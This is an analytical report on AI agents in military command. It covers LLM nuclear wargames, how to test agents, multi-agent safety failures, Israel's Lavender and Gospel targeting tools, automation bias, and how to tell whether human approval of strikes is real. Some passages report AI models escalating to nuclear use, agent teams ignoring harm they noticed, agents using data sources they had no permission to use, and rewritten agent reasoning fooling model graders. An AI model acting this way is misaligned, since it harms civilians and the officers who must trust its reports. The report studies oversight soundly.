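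The authors judged the Adaptive Staff the most effective and resilient design. In it, people and agents work in continuous feedback loops, with officers correcting the agents' work as the situation develops. The scenarios, described in American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), covered a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, a campaign of missile strikes and an invasion. They are demanding because they involve supply, timing and political aims as well as targets.

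If the ranking is right, the best design keeps people closely involved rather than leaving command to an AI. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers who can verify recommendations and take over if the network fails. However, their study compared ways of organising people and agents, so it can't show how well agents would do alone. The Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military agents. This is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, although a supplier would not obviously gain from finding that agents need close human involvement.

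### Language models in simulated crises

The enemy in COA-GPT's test followed a script. Researchers have also put language models in charge of both sides, so each side faces an opponent that can adapt. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

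Payne, a scholar at King's College London, then ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

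| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 0 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 14 percent |

The last column includes cases of all-out war that the model did not choose. Gemini chose all-out war once, while both of GPT-5.2's cases came from the accident rule, which escalated choices that were already extreme.

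GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it won none of the games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The models predicted their opponents' actions fairly well until the opponents changed their behaviour. In one game with a deadline, Gemini's output included the possibility that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats was hiding a real attack, but still predicted a threat instead of a strike. A military planner faces the same difficulty in judging whether an enemy who has been quiet for three weeks will attack.

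In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options ranging from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly. The furthest any model backed down was to return to the starting position, in 6.9 percent of its choices.

We can't estimate from these games how often Maven or Agent Network would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne asked general-purpose models to play national leaders, with rules that rewarded winning. A fielded system has different instructions, narrower tools and people who can reject its output. The sample is also small, newer models have replaced all three that played, and a model may act differently when its input resembles a game. Payne has put the code and results online, so other researchers can rerun the games with current models.

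The games are better evidence about the range of options that a planning assistant might offer. A level 3 system might give a commander three courses of action, all of them attacks. The commander would have full authority to choose but would not see withdrawal listed. Developers could easily require the software to include a withdrawal or a pause every time, but this would not ensure that the model describes that option fairly.

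### Longer tasks, wrong guesses and the limits of computation

General AI capabilities have improved quickly since these experiments. METR, an organisation that measures them, tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for a year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about 270 hours.

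A Ukrainian brigade commander's staff needs six to twelve hours to plan a combat action, so the length of the work is probably no longer the main obstacle. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks whose answers evaluators can check. A model can run its code, see it fail and try again, while a military planner can test a plan before the attack only in a simulation, whose enemy may be nothing like the real one. A 50% success rate would also be poor for orders to a brigade.

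Another measure is how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. On the same measure, the firm's October figures were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. In a plan, one such question might be whether a bridge can carry a 60-tonne tank. If the model declines to answer, the staff can check by phone, but a confident guess could leave a column stuck at the river. The wide range suggests that developers can reduce guessing considerably, and that the most capable model isn't always the best one for a headquarters.

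Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of SAP, argues that language models must make errors on tasks that need more computation than they do for each token. His point is sound for a model that has to answer immediately. For example, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1, or about 2.4 billion billion, ways to assign 20 aircraft to 20 targets, one to each, and no model can compare them all while writing one token. But an agent that works through a thousand tokens has about a thousand times as much computation available, and it can also pass the problem to an ordinary program. A standard method finds the best assignment in a number of steps on the order of 20³, or 8,000, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. CSET's proposal already divides the work this way, with conventional scheduling methods for the flights and narrow roles for language models.

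Real air plans are harder, because tankers, crews and timing all interact, and nobody knows a method that always finds the best schedule quickly. Human planners face the same limit and use schedules that are good enough. Sikka's argument is therefore a reason to distrust a language model's unaided arithmetic, but it doesn't show that an agent must plan worse than a human staff.

The agent still has to describe the problem correctly to the scheduling program. If it leaves out cloud cover, the program will optimize a schedule that assigns infrared weapons to targets they can't detect through the cloud. Another program can quickly check that no aircraft is scheduled to be in two places at once and that no tanker is scheduled to deliver more fuel than it carries, but it can't confirm that the enemy will still be at the bridge on Friday.

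## Can such a system be tested well enough to trust?

A commander who receives ten options in eight seconds can't check them all, and has to rely partly on how the software performed in tests. The Pentagon has promised to test Agent Network rigorously, but the tests will be useful only to the extent that an agent's behaviour in them predicts its behaviour in a war.

Engineers set out the reasoning in an assurance case, which has three parts. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers observed. In the argument, engineers explain why observations of one version, under test conditions, support the claim about the system in use. For an agent that looks for missile launchers, the claim might be that fewer than one in 1,000 of the targets it nominates is a civilian vehicle. The evidence might be several thousand correct nominations at a desert range.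 For the argument, engineers would have to show that traffic, sensors and weather at the range resemble those in the war zone, and that the agent has not changed since it was tested.

Richard and colleagues think agents do more damage to the argument than to the claim or the evidence. A test team can state a clear claim, collect plenty of evidence and complete every required step, and still have no good reason to expect the agent to behave in the field as it did in testing.

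### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the agent fails each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use the exact version for side effects that no patient had in a small trial, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*.

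Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would still allow 13 failures over the 13,000 strikes of the opening weeks in Iran.

A simulator can run 3,000 trials quickly, but making them independent is harder. If all 6,000 of one company's solutions in the Air Force's DASH 2 trial had been valid, the formula would put the failure rate below 0.05 percent. But they covered only about 20 problems, and solutions to the same problem share a map, weather and enemy, so they may well succeed or fail together. If they always did, the 6,000 solutions would count as about 20 trials, and the formula would only put the failure rate below about 14 percent.

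The formula also assumes that p stays the same. But an agent's memory grows every day it works, staff may connect it to new tools and data, and its model may change. The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Testers would have to run 100 trials a day to finish 3,000 clean ones in that time, and they would have to start over with the next model unless they could show that the old results still applied.

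An enemy can also seek out the conditions in which the agent fails. The agent might mistake fuel tankers for launchers only when they drive in convoy without lights, a condition that occurs in one of every 2,000 random test scenarios. Testers who run 3,000 scenarios would have a 22 percent chance of never seeing the mistake, but an enemy who finds it could send out such a convoy every night. The 3/n bound applies to the average failure rate over the conditions that testers sampled, while the enemy is looking for the worst case. Testers can look for it too by attacking the agent themselves, but if they find nothing, they can't turn that result into a failure rate because nobody knows how much better the enemy's search will be.

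### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

The trial count is one example of a wider difficulty. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. They then asked what each practice assumes about the system under test, identified eight assumptions in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

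| Group | What established tests assume |
|---|---|
| Behaviour can be specified | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one; they know the inputs in advance; the set of connected tools and platforms is fixed |
| Behaviour stays stable | Repeated trials come from one steady process; results remain valid until somebody declares a change; the objective doesn't move |
| Behaviour survives combination | A part works in the assembled system as it did alone |
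| Behaviour can be supervised | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to step in |

In their scenario for the first group, an agent reassigns units across a theatre. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and, an hour before the main attack begins, moving the unit that screens it. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and might test only the first. The tester could add a class for moves that expose an attack, but would still have to think of every other such distinction beforehand.

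The scenario for stability is a naval task group whose agent maintains the shared map from one watch to the next. The agent passes on its own inferences along with the sensor reports, without marking which is which. After a few weeks, it is working from a memory that no tester has seen. Because nobody has changed the software, the usual procedure doesn't require a new test.

Tests of civilian agents support the worry about repeated trials. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with the randomness setting at zero where possible. Their consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always passes or always fails a task scores 1, while one that passes four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and overall reliability improved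 only slightly over two years of new releases. Many models coped well with broken tools but did worse with reworded instructions. The tasks were customer service and general research, and newer models have since replaced even the latest ones in the study. Still, accuracy rose considerably over the same two years while reliability improved more slowly, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily more reliable.

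In a scenario about combining AI agents, a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different timetables and different positions for the same units. No test of one agent alone could reveal the conflict. Human staff officers used to catch such conflicts by talking to each other, but the planning agent has replaced those conversations.

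To discuss supervision, Richard and colleagues return to the agent that reassigns units. It produces proposals at its own pace, so officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. Officers approve more proposals as the agent improves, but also as approving becomes a habit, so a tester can't tell from a 99 percent approval rate which of the two has happened.

### Why a team of agents checks less than one

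An assembled system can be worse than its parts even if nobody makes a planning error. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker using two models together got unsafe output 43 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent using either model alone.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar effect with no attacker. They asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, because treating the necessary 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each would already bring the average to $1,080. They had to decide which goal to give up.

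In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project-manager agent split it into eight pieces for eight coding agents, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the two weakest. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So neither a model's general ability nor its record when working alone is a good guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

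The researchers had another model read the transcripts to see whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Agents kept to their own parts of the work, and some that saw the harm ignored it or left it to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers chose how to organise each team but not how much it checked.

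Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Group chat helped only some models. The most effective approach was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any other agent's work, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the job. In the planning scenario, one agent would be responsible for making sure the supply, strike and reconnaissance plans fit together, and could rewrite any of them.

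Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on civilian work, so the sizes of these gaps may not be the same in a military headquarters. The remedy would be easy for a military to try, though. Its main weakness is probably that a safety lead running on the same model may overlook the same things as the agents it checks.

### Claims that tests could still support

Richard and colleagues think public methods for testing agents can't support a broad claim such as "this system is safe for command", but could support narrower claims as the methods mature.

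One claim to test is that the agent is fit for a particular role within stated limits. For example, it might be allowed to redirect surveillance drones in one sector for three days, using twelve named data sources. Developers of self-driving cars already define the roads, speeds and weather for which they test. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance, partly because the enemy is trying to push the agent outside its limits.

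Trusting the tests also depends on testers being able to recognise when a system reaches a correct answer by unacceptable means. An agent might find the right launcher after consulting a database it had no permission to use, and a test that scored only the final answer would pass it. Checking every step of 3,000 runs by hand would take too long, so testers may want another model to grade them. But Richard and colleagues cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. They would use such graders to decide which runs people should inspect, not to certify a system.

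The most useful claim for targeting seems to be that certain rules hold whatever the agent does. An ordinary program can sit between the agent and the weapons network and block any strike order that lacks an officer's authorisation or a check against the no-strike list from the last ten minutes. Testers can examine that program without predicting the agent's behaviour. But the program would not have saved the school in Minab if the school was missing from the list, and nobody can write "excessive civilian harm" as a rule that simple.

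Testers could also measure how much an agent's behaviour normally varies between identical runs, which would let them notice when it starts to change.

The review acknowledges several limits. It covers only public documents, and secret programmes may have solved some of these problems. It infers the weaknesses from how agents work and includes no original experiments. Many of the methods it proposes are new and untested in military command. It also leaves out how to prove that people can supervise an agent, because that requires studies of human operators.

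Narrow claims suit narrow delegation, such as one task in one sector. They can't simply be added up to cover a theatre of war, because agents weaken the assumption that such claims can be combined, among others.

### Promoting software as armies promote officers

Militaries have never demanded this much proof from people. An army gives a new lieutenant a platoon without first seeing 3,000 error-free decisions, watches the results and may later assign a company. Weapons also enter service in stages, and crews report faults. On this view, the agent only has to do better than the staff it would replace. If officers got a type of decision wrong 2 percent of the time, about 150 error-free trials would be enough to show that the agent did better under the same conditions.

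Official guidance partly follows this approach. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testing of AI-enabled systems to continue once they are in operation, although the manual, as issued, excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) recommends assurance-case arguments, continuous and adversarial testing, and certification task by task. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise treats safety as work that continues throughout a system's life. Rabanser and colleagues would require greater reliability as people delegate more to a system. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, they argue, but unacceptable if it acts on its own.

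The comparison with officers is a good one, but only if the record belongs to the system being promoted and the early stages resemble the later ones. Unlike a lieutenant who becomes a captain, an agent may have a new model every few months. As one remedy, Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed its tests, feeding it a sample of the live data, and comparing its behaviour with that of the agent in service. Even with the same model, a good month of directing drones over one valley is little evidence that an agent can divide scarce missiles between two ports.

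Mistakes must stay small while the agent is learning. This is harder with software, because a faulty update can reach every headquarters on the same day, while a poor lieutenant endangers only one platoon. But engineers can also replay a software failure hundreds of times and send a correction to every copy.

Most importantly, someone has to notice the failures. At the Iran campaign's early pace of about 340 targets a day, an agent that recommended every target would complete 3,000 trials in nine days. Sensors quickly show whether a missile hit, but take much longer to show whether the building was a barracks. If staff discover only one failure in five, the bound on the failure rate becomes 3 ÷ (0.2 × n), so 3,000 apparently clean recommendations show only that the rate is below 1 in 200.

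Somebody then has to act on what they notice. The Pentagon's January strategy makes a serious case for learning in the field, with feedback from operators "within days not years". The same document lists test and evaluation among the areas to clear of "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth says the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". That could mean faster tests or fewer of them. Richard and colleagues propose giving test evidence an expiry condition and making a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For staged release to work, that person or office would need the power to take an agent out of service mid-campaign, over the objections of the commanders using it.

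## Does human approval still decide anything?

When tests can't show that an agent's recommendations are safe, the officer who approves each strike has to catch the errors the tests missed. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. If officers stop 40 of the 50, ten wrong strikes remain. If they stop only two, 48 remain, and the force hits almost the same targets as it would have without human approval.

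The number of bad targets the officers stop depends mainly on five things. To judge the suspected launcher under the trees, an officer needs time to look, and evidence other than the software's own label, such as the original video or a radio intercept. The officer also needs the skill to tell a launcher from a long lorry, and to know when the software tends to confuse them. Officers have to be able to refuse without being punished, because an officer who is reprimanded for every launcher that escapes will soon start approving strikes on lorries. And somebody has to record the refusals, or the force can't find out whether its officers are stopping 40 bad targets or two.

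### How many minutes each target gets

At 1,000 targets a day, the American pace on the first day of the war in Iran, a force strikes one target every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers on duty at all times work 14,400 minutes a day between them, so they have 14.4 minutes for each target. At 5,000 targets a day they have 2.9 minutes.

These figures assume that one reviewer handles each target, that reviewers do nothing else, and that targets arrive evenly. In practice an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander may all have to look at the same target. If all three come from the same ten people, each has a third of the time:

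| Targets a day | One reviewer per target | Three reviewers per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes each |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 58 seconds each |

Reviewing targets before a war leaves more time for the rest once it starts. If staff had already reviewed 800 of the first day's 1,000 targets, the ten reviewers would have 72 minutes for each of the other 200. But an old approval covers the site as it was then, and the school in Minab shows why reviewers should spend some of the saved time rechecking earlier approvals.

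A commander can always get more time to check each target by adding reviewers or striking fewer targets. The main reason not to is the military value of speed. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, accepts that AI gives a force an advantage if it lets the force observe, decide and act faster than its enemy. A mobile launcher may fire during a ten-minute check, but the same delay usually matters very little for a building, which will still be there.

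### What the Gospel and Lavender did

The most detailed public testimony about approving many AI-assisted targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts an Israeli newspaper's report of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014.

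Two software tools helped supply targets. One of them, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests buildings and other structures. According to Trabucco and Larsen, two other programs first sort large amounts of data, and the Gospel combines the results with further sources to recommend a target. The recommendation goes to a "targeting room" with a legal adviser, an intelligence officer, an operations officer, an air force engineer and a munitions expert.

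Trabucco and Larsen report that the Gospel can produce 200 targets in ten days, while 25 to 30 analysts would need about 200 days. At that rate, each target would take one analyst 25 to 30 working days. An officer with 14 minutes can check parts of a target's file but can't repeat the work behind it. This is close to Davidovic's objection that whoever assembles the evidence has already shaped the decision.

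Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to accounts that Fortune (2024) summarised but could not verify. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which learns from examples of both militants and civilians, this method has examples only of suspected militants and searches everyone else for people who resemble them. Officers then choose the score above which a person may become a target.

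A book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. It suggests that the clues could include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Civilians who flee their homes in a war also change phones and addresses, so a clue that worked in peacetime could become much weaker just as the army began to rely on it. Fortune also reports that the training data included some civil defence workers, whose habits would have counted as signs of militancy.

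A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked phones and alerted operators when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but could not confirm its technical details. The organization warns that phone location is not accurate enough to show that a specific person is in a specific building, since people in a war change devices and numbers.

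### The 20-second check

Abraham (2024) based *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with these tools during the war. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had chosen a name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man, and said people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

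The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, based on a hand check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that each target was a man would have caught few of these errors. Even if one in ten of the 3,700 was a woman, the check would have left 3,330 of them on the list.

A shortage of time does not explain the 20-second checks very well. Ten reviewers on duty at all times could have checked all 37,000 names in 37 days, spending 14.4 minutes on each. The army struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, which would have left the same ten reviewers 34 minutes for each. Fortune's summary suggests that the checks were short because most people on the list were of low importance. If so, commanders could have had longer checks but did not think junior militants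 were worth the effort.

The army denies nearly all of this. In an account last updated on 19 October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) calls it "completely false" that the tools select targets autonomously or that the army uses them to strike in breach of international law. The IDF says that the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to examine, and that Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives". It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Staff must also weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike separately, not by category.

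That last rule contradicts another part of Abraham's report, in which officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. But the army's account mostly describes what its rules require. It gives no figures for how long analysts spent on a name or how many names they rejected, so their work could have been hurried even under strict rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and says the crucial question is whether analysts carried out a proper second check before a name reached the team that handled the strike.

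Trabucco and Larsen write that Israeli protocol requires the chief of staff or the deputy to approve a strike on an individual, which is hard to reconcile with mass approval. Neither could have studied thousands of files in a few weeks. Either few of the 37,000 people named were targeted individually, or somebody approved them in bulk.

### What later investigations added

Human Rights Watch found technical evidence that does not depend on Abraham's sources. In a February 2023 presentation, Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. If that tool was Lavender, the presentation is evidence against the army's description of it as a database, because a tool that rates people does more than store data. Human Rights Watch also found data that the army had apparently put online by mistake and that seemed to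 come from systems for tracking evacuation and projecting civilian harm. The population figures in this data matched a ten-year-old census. An officer who relied on them could consider each strike carefully and still badly underestimate the number of people nearby. However, Human Rights Watch could not document when, where or how much the army used any of these tools.

People familiar with the army's practices said it had greatly raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept, according to a report in NZ Herald based on more than a dozen interviews. Some thought automation had made this possible by producing so many low-level targets. The Jerusalem Post reported that the army told The Washington Post the tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage. Both accounts could be true if the tools made each strike more accurate but also allowed many more strikes.

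RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. If analysts rejected names, those rejections may not have changed the model, which could have kept flagging similar people.

In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* added testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is four times as many as in the 2024 report. But Abraham co-directed the film, which also draws on earlier reporting, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. The same month, in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found that Lavender violated the law of war. The army repeated its denial in October.

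The film *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) calls the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. If that is correct, people did control the outcome, but they did so earlier, when they set Lavender's score threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths. Those choices had far more influence than the officer who spent 20 seconds on a name. A single decision to lower the threshold by a few points could add thousands of people to the list.

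### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists studied it long before current AI tools. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), which Trabucco and Larsen cite, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed problems it failed to report, and they did worse on the monitoring task than people without it. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

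Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers worse at reviewing the software's advice than no course would, if it teaches them what the software can do but not how it fails.

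Participants also relied more on an adviser that the researchers had described as highly competent. Good test results could have a similar effect on officers. If a headquarters announces that a new targeting tool scored 97 percent, its staff may check the tool's output less.

A third experiment came closer to a decision to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed people images of enemies and civilians and asked them to identify one and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. However, the images were deliberately hard to remember, and it is sensible to defer when you are unsure and have no reason to think the adviser is guessing.

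None of these participants was doing a targeting officer's job. Officers know more about their targets, but they are also tired, answer to superiors and may see hundreds of recommendations in a shift. The experiments show that people often defer to a machine when they have the authority to overrule it, but not how often officers using Maven or Lavender do so.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews have supervised automatic weapons for decades, a much narrower task than directing a campaign. Even so, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three allied airmen.

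On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. A UK Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery also lacked its normal communications link with other units, so its crew had little independent information. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

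On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired without a further order once they were ready.

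Soldiers approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew (level 3), while the system that killed the F/A-18's pilot needed no approval (level 4). Requiring human approval would not have been enough to prevent both incidents.

The crews' job was also very hard because almost everything in the sky was friendly. According to the US Defense Science Board's review, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at or near areas that Patriots defended. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. The board found that crews were nonetheless using a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks.

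People can also be less reliable than the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A rule that made the crew check the recorded altitude before firing might have prevented the attack, while more freedom to override the machine would not have.

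### Approving rules instead of each target

Approving a strike just before it happens is often not the best way for people to exercise control. An officer who plans an air defence ahead of time, with a map, a lawyer and a flight schedule, can think more carefully than one who has a minute to decide. Crews on Aegis ships write rules in advance for which tracks the system may engage, based on features such as speed, height and direction. They can also turn a key that stops the ship's missiles from firing. A captain who permits automatic fire only against fast, low objects approaching from the open sea has made a real decision, even if nobody approves the individual shots. US policy on human judgment is compatible with this view.

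Control through rules works when people can predict what the rules will permit. The effects of a rule for missiles approaching one ship during the next hour are fairly easy to predict. An officer who approves the rule "Strike anyone who scores above 80" in advance doesn't know whom it covers, and the group changes as people move house or get new phones. The limits on targets, area and duration that the ICRC wants would make a rule's effects easier to predict, but somebody also needs the authority to suspend a rule when conditions change.

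Software can also help people check individual targets. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a night-time strike decision with a 90-second window. An ally's software has produced the recommendation with a confidence of 0.94, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article proposes five procedures for such cases:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
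- Staff flag recommendations that rest on doubtful data or come from a recently updated model.
- A second person with authority approves strikes above a set level of risk to civilians.
- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not come from the AI.
- A review after the strike records the model, its confidence and the evidence that staff used.

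These questions would help, especially the one about evidence from outside the AI, but asking five in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each, including the answer. The flag changes the paperwork and may trigger a later review, but it does not stop the strike. A tired crew could learn to recite the whole procedure in a minute without doubting anything.

Mandatory checks in the software would be harder to skip. A program could hide the AI's label until the reviewer has recorded an independent judgment from the original video. It could also block the order if the newest image is more than 48 hours old, or send every tenth target to a second reviewer who can't see the first reviewer's answer. If these checks take ten minutes, ten reviewers can approve at most 1,440 targets a day, and a commander who wants 5,000 needs 35 reviewers on duty. The software then limits the pace of strikes to what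 people can check. Commanders would sometimes need an override for urgent threats, and the software should record who used it and why.

### When a level 3 system works as level 4

A level 3 system waits for human approval. If replacing the approval button with a countdown would change almost none of the strikes, the system works as level 4 in practice.

According to testimony in Abraham's report, human approval decided little when the army used Lavender in the first weeks of the war, because reviewers checked almost nothing except whether the target was a man. The army denies that this was ever the case. The public evidence favours the view that checks were often cursory, since several groups of insiders have described them that way and the army has responded mainly by citing its rules. Logs of what analysts opened, how long they looked and what they rejected could settle much of the dispute.

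An approval rate alone is a poor measure of how well officers catch wrong targets. Suppose two headquarters each approve 99 percent of 1,000 recommendations. In one, ten targets are wrong and officers reject all ten. In the other, 60 are wrong, and officers reject ten of them and approve the other 50.

The most direct test is to plant errors. Testers could add known civilian vehicles and out-of-date buildings to the queue, with a software block that prevents any approved fake from reaching a weapon. If reviewers stop none of 60 planted errors, the 3/n rule implies that they would catch less than about 5 percent of such errors. Testers should plant errors during the busiest hours as well as quiet ones, and tell reviewers that the tests exist but not when they happen.

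| Record | What real approval looks like | What level 4 in practice looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Reviewers stop most of them, even at busy times | Reviewers stop few, or stop them only when it is quiet |
| Time on each target | Longer for doubtful or risky targets | The same few seconds for nearly all |
| Evidence opened | Original video, recent images, sources outside the AI | Only the software's summary |
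| Refusals | Reasons on file, which developers use to correct the software | No reasons, or no record at all |
| After a refusal | The target needs new evidence before it returns | The same target returns until somebody approves it |
| Officers who refuse often | Superiors examine whether they were right | Superiors move them to other work |
| Results of strikes | Staff trace wrong strikes back to the approval | Staff count only whether the weapon hit |

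## What slows adoption once the technology works

Even after software passes its tests and officers can check its output properly, most units may wait years for it. Maven is the best-documented American case. The Pentagon began the project in 2017, and it was saving a lot of labour in exercises in 2023 and 2024, but the order to make it a permanent programme came only in March 2026.

### From a demonstration to 100,000 users

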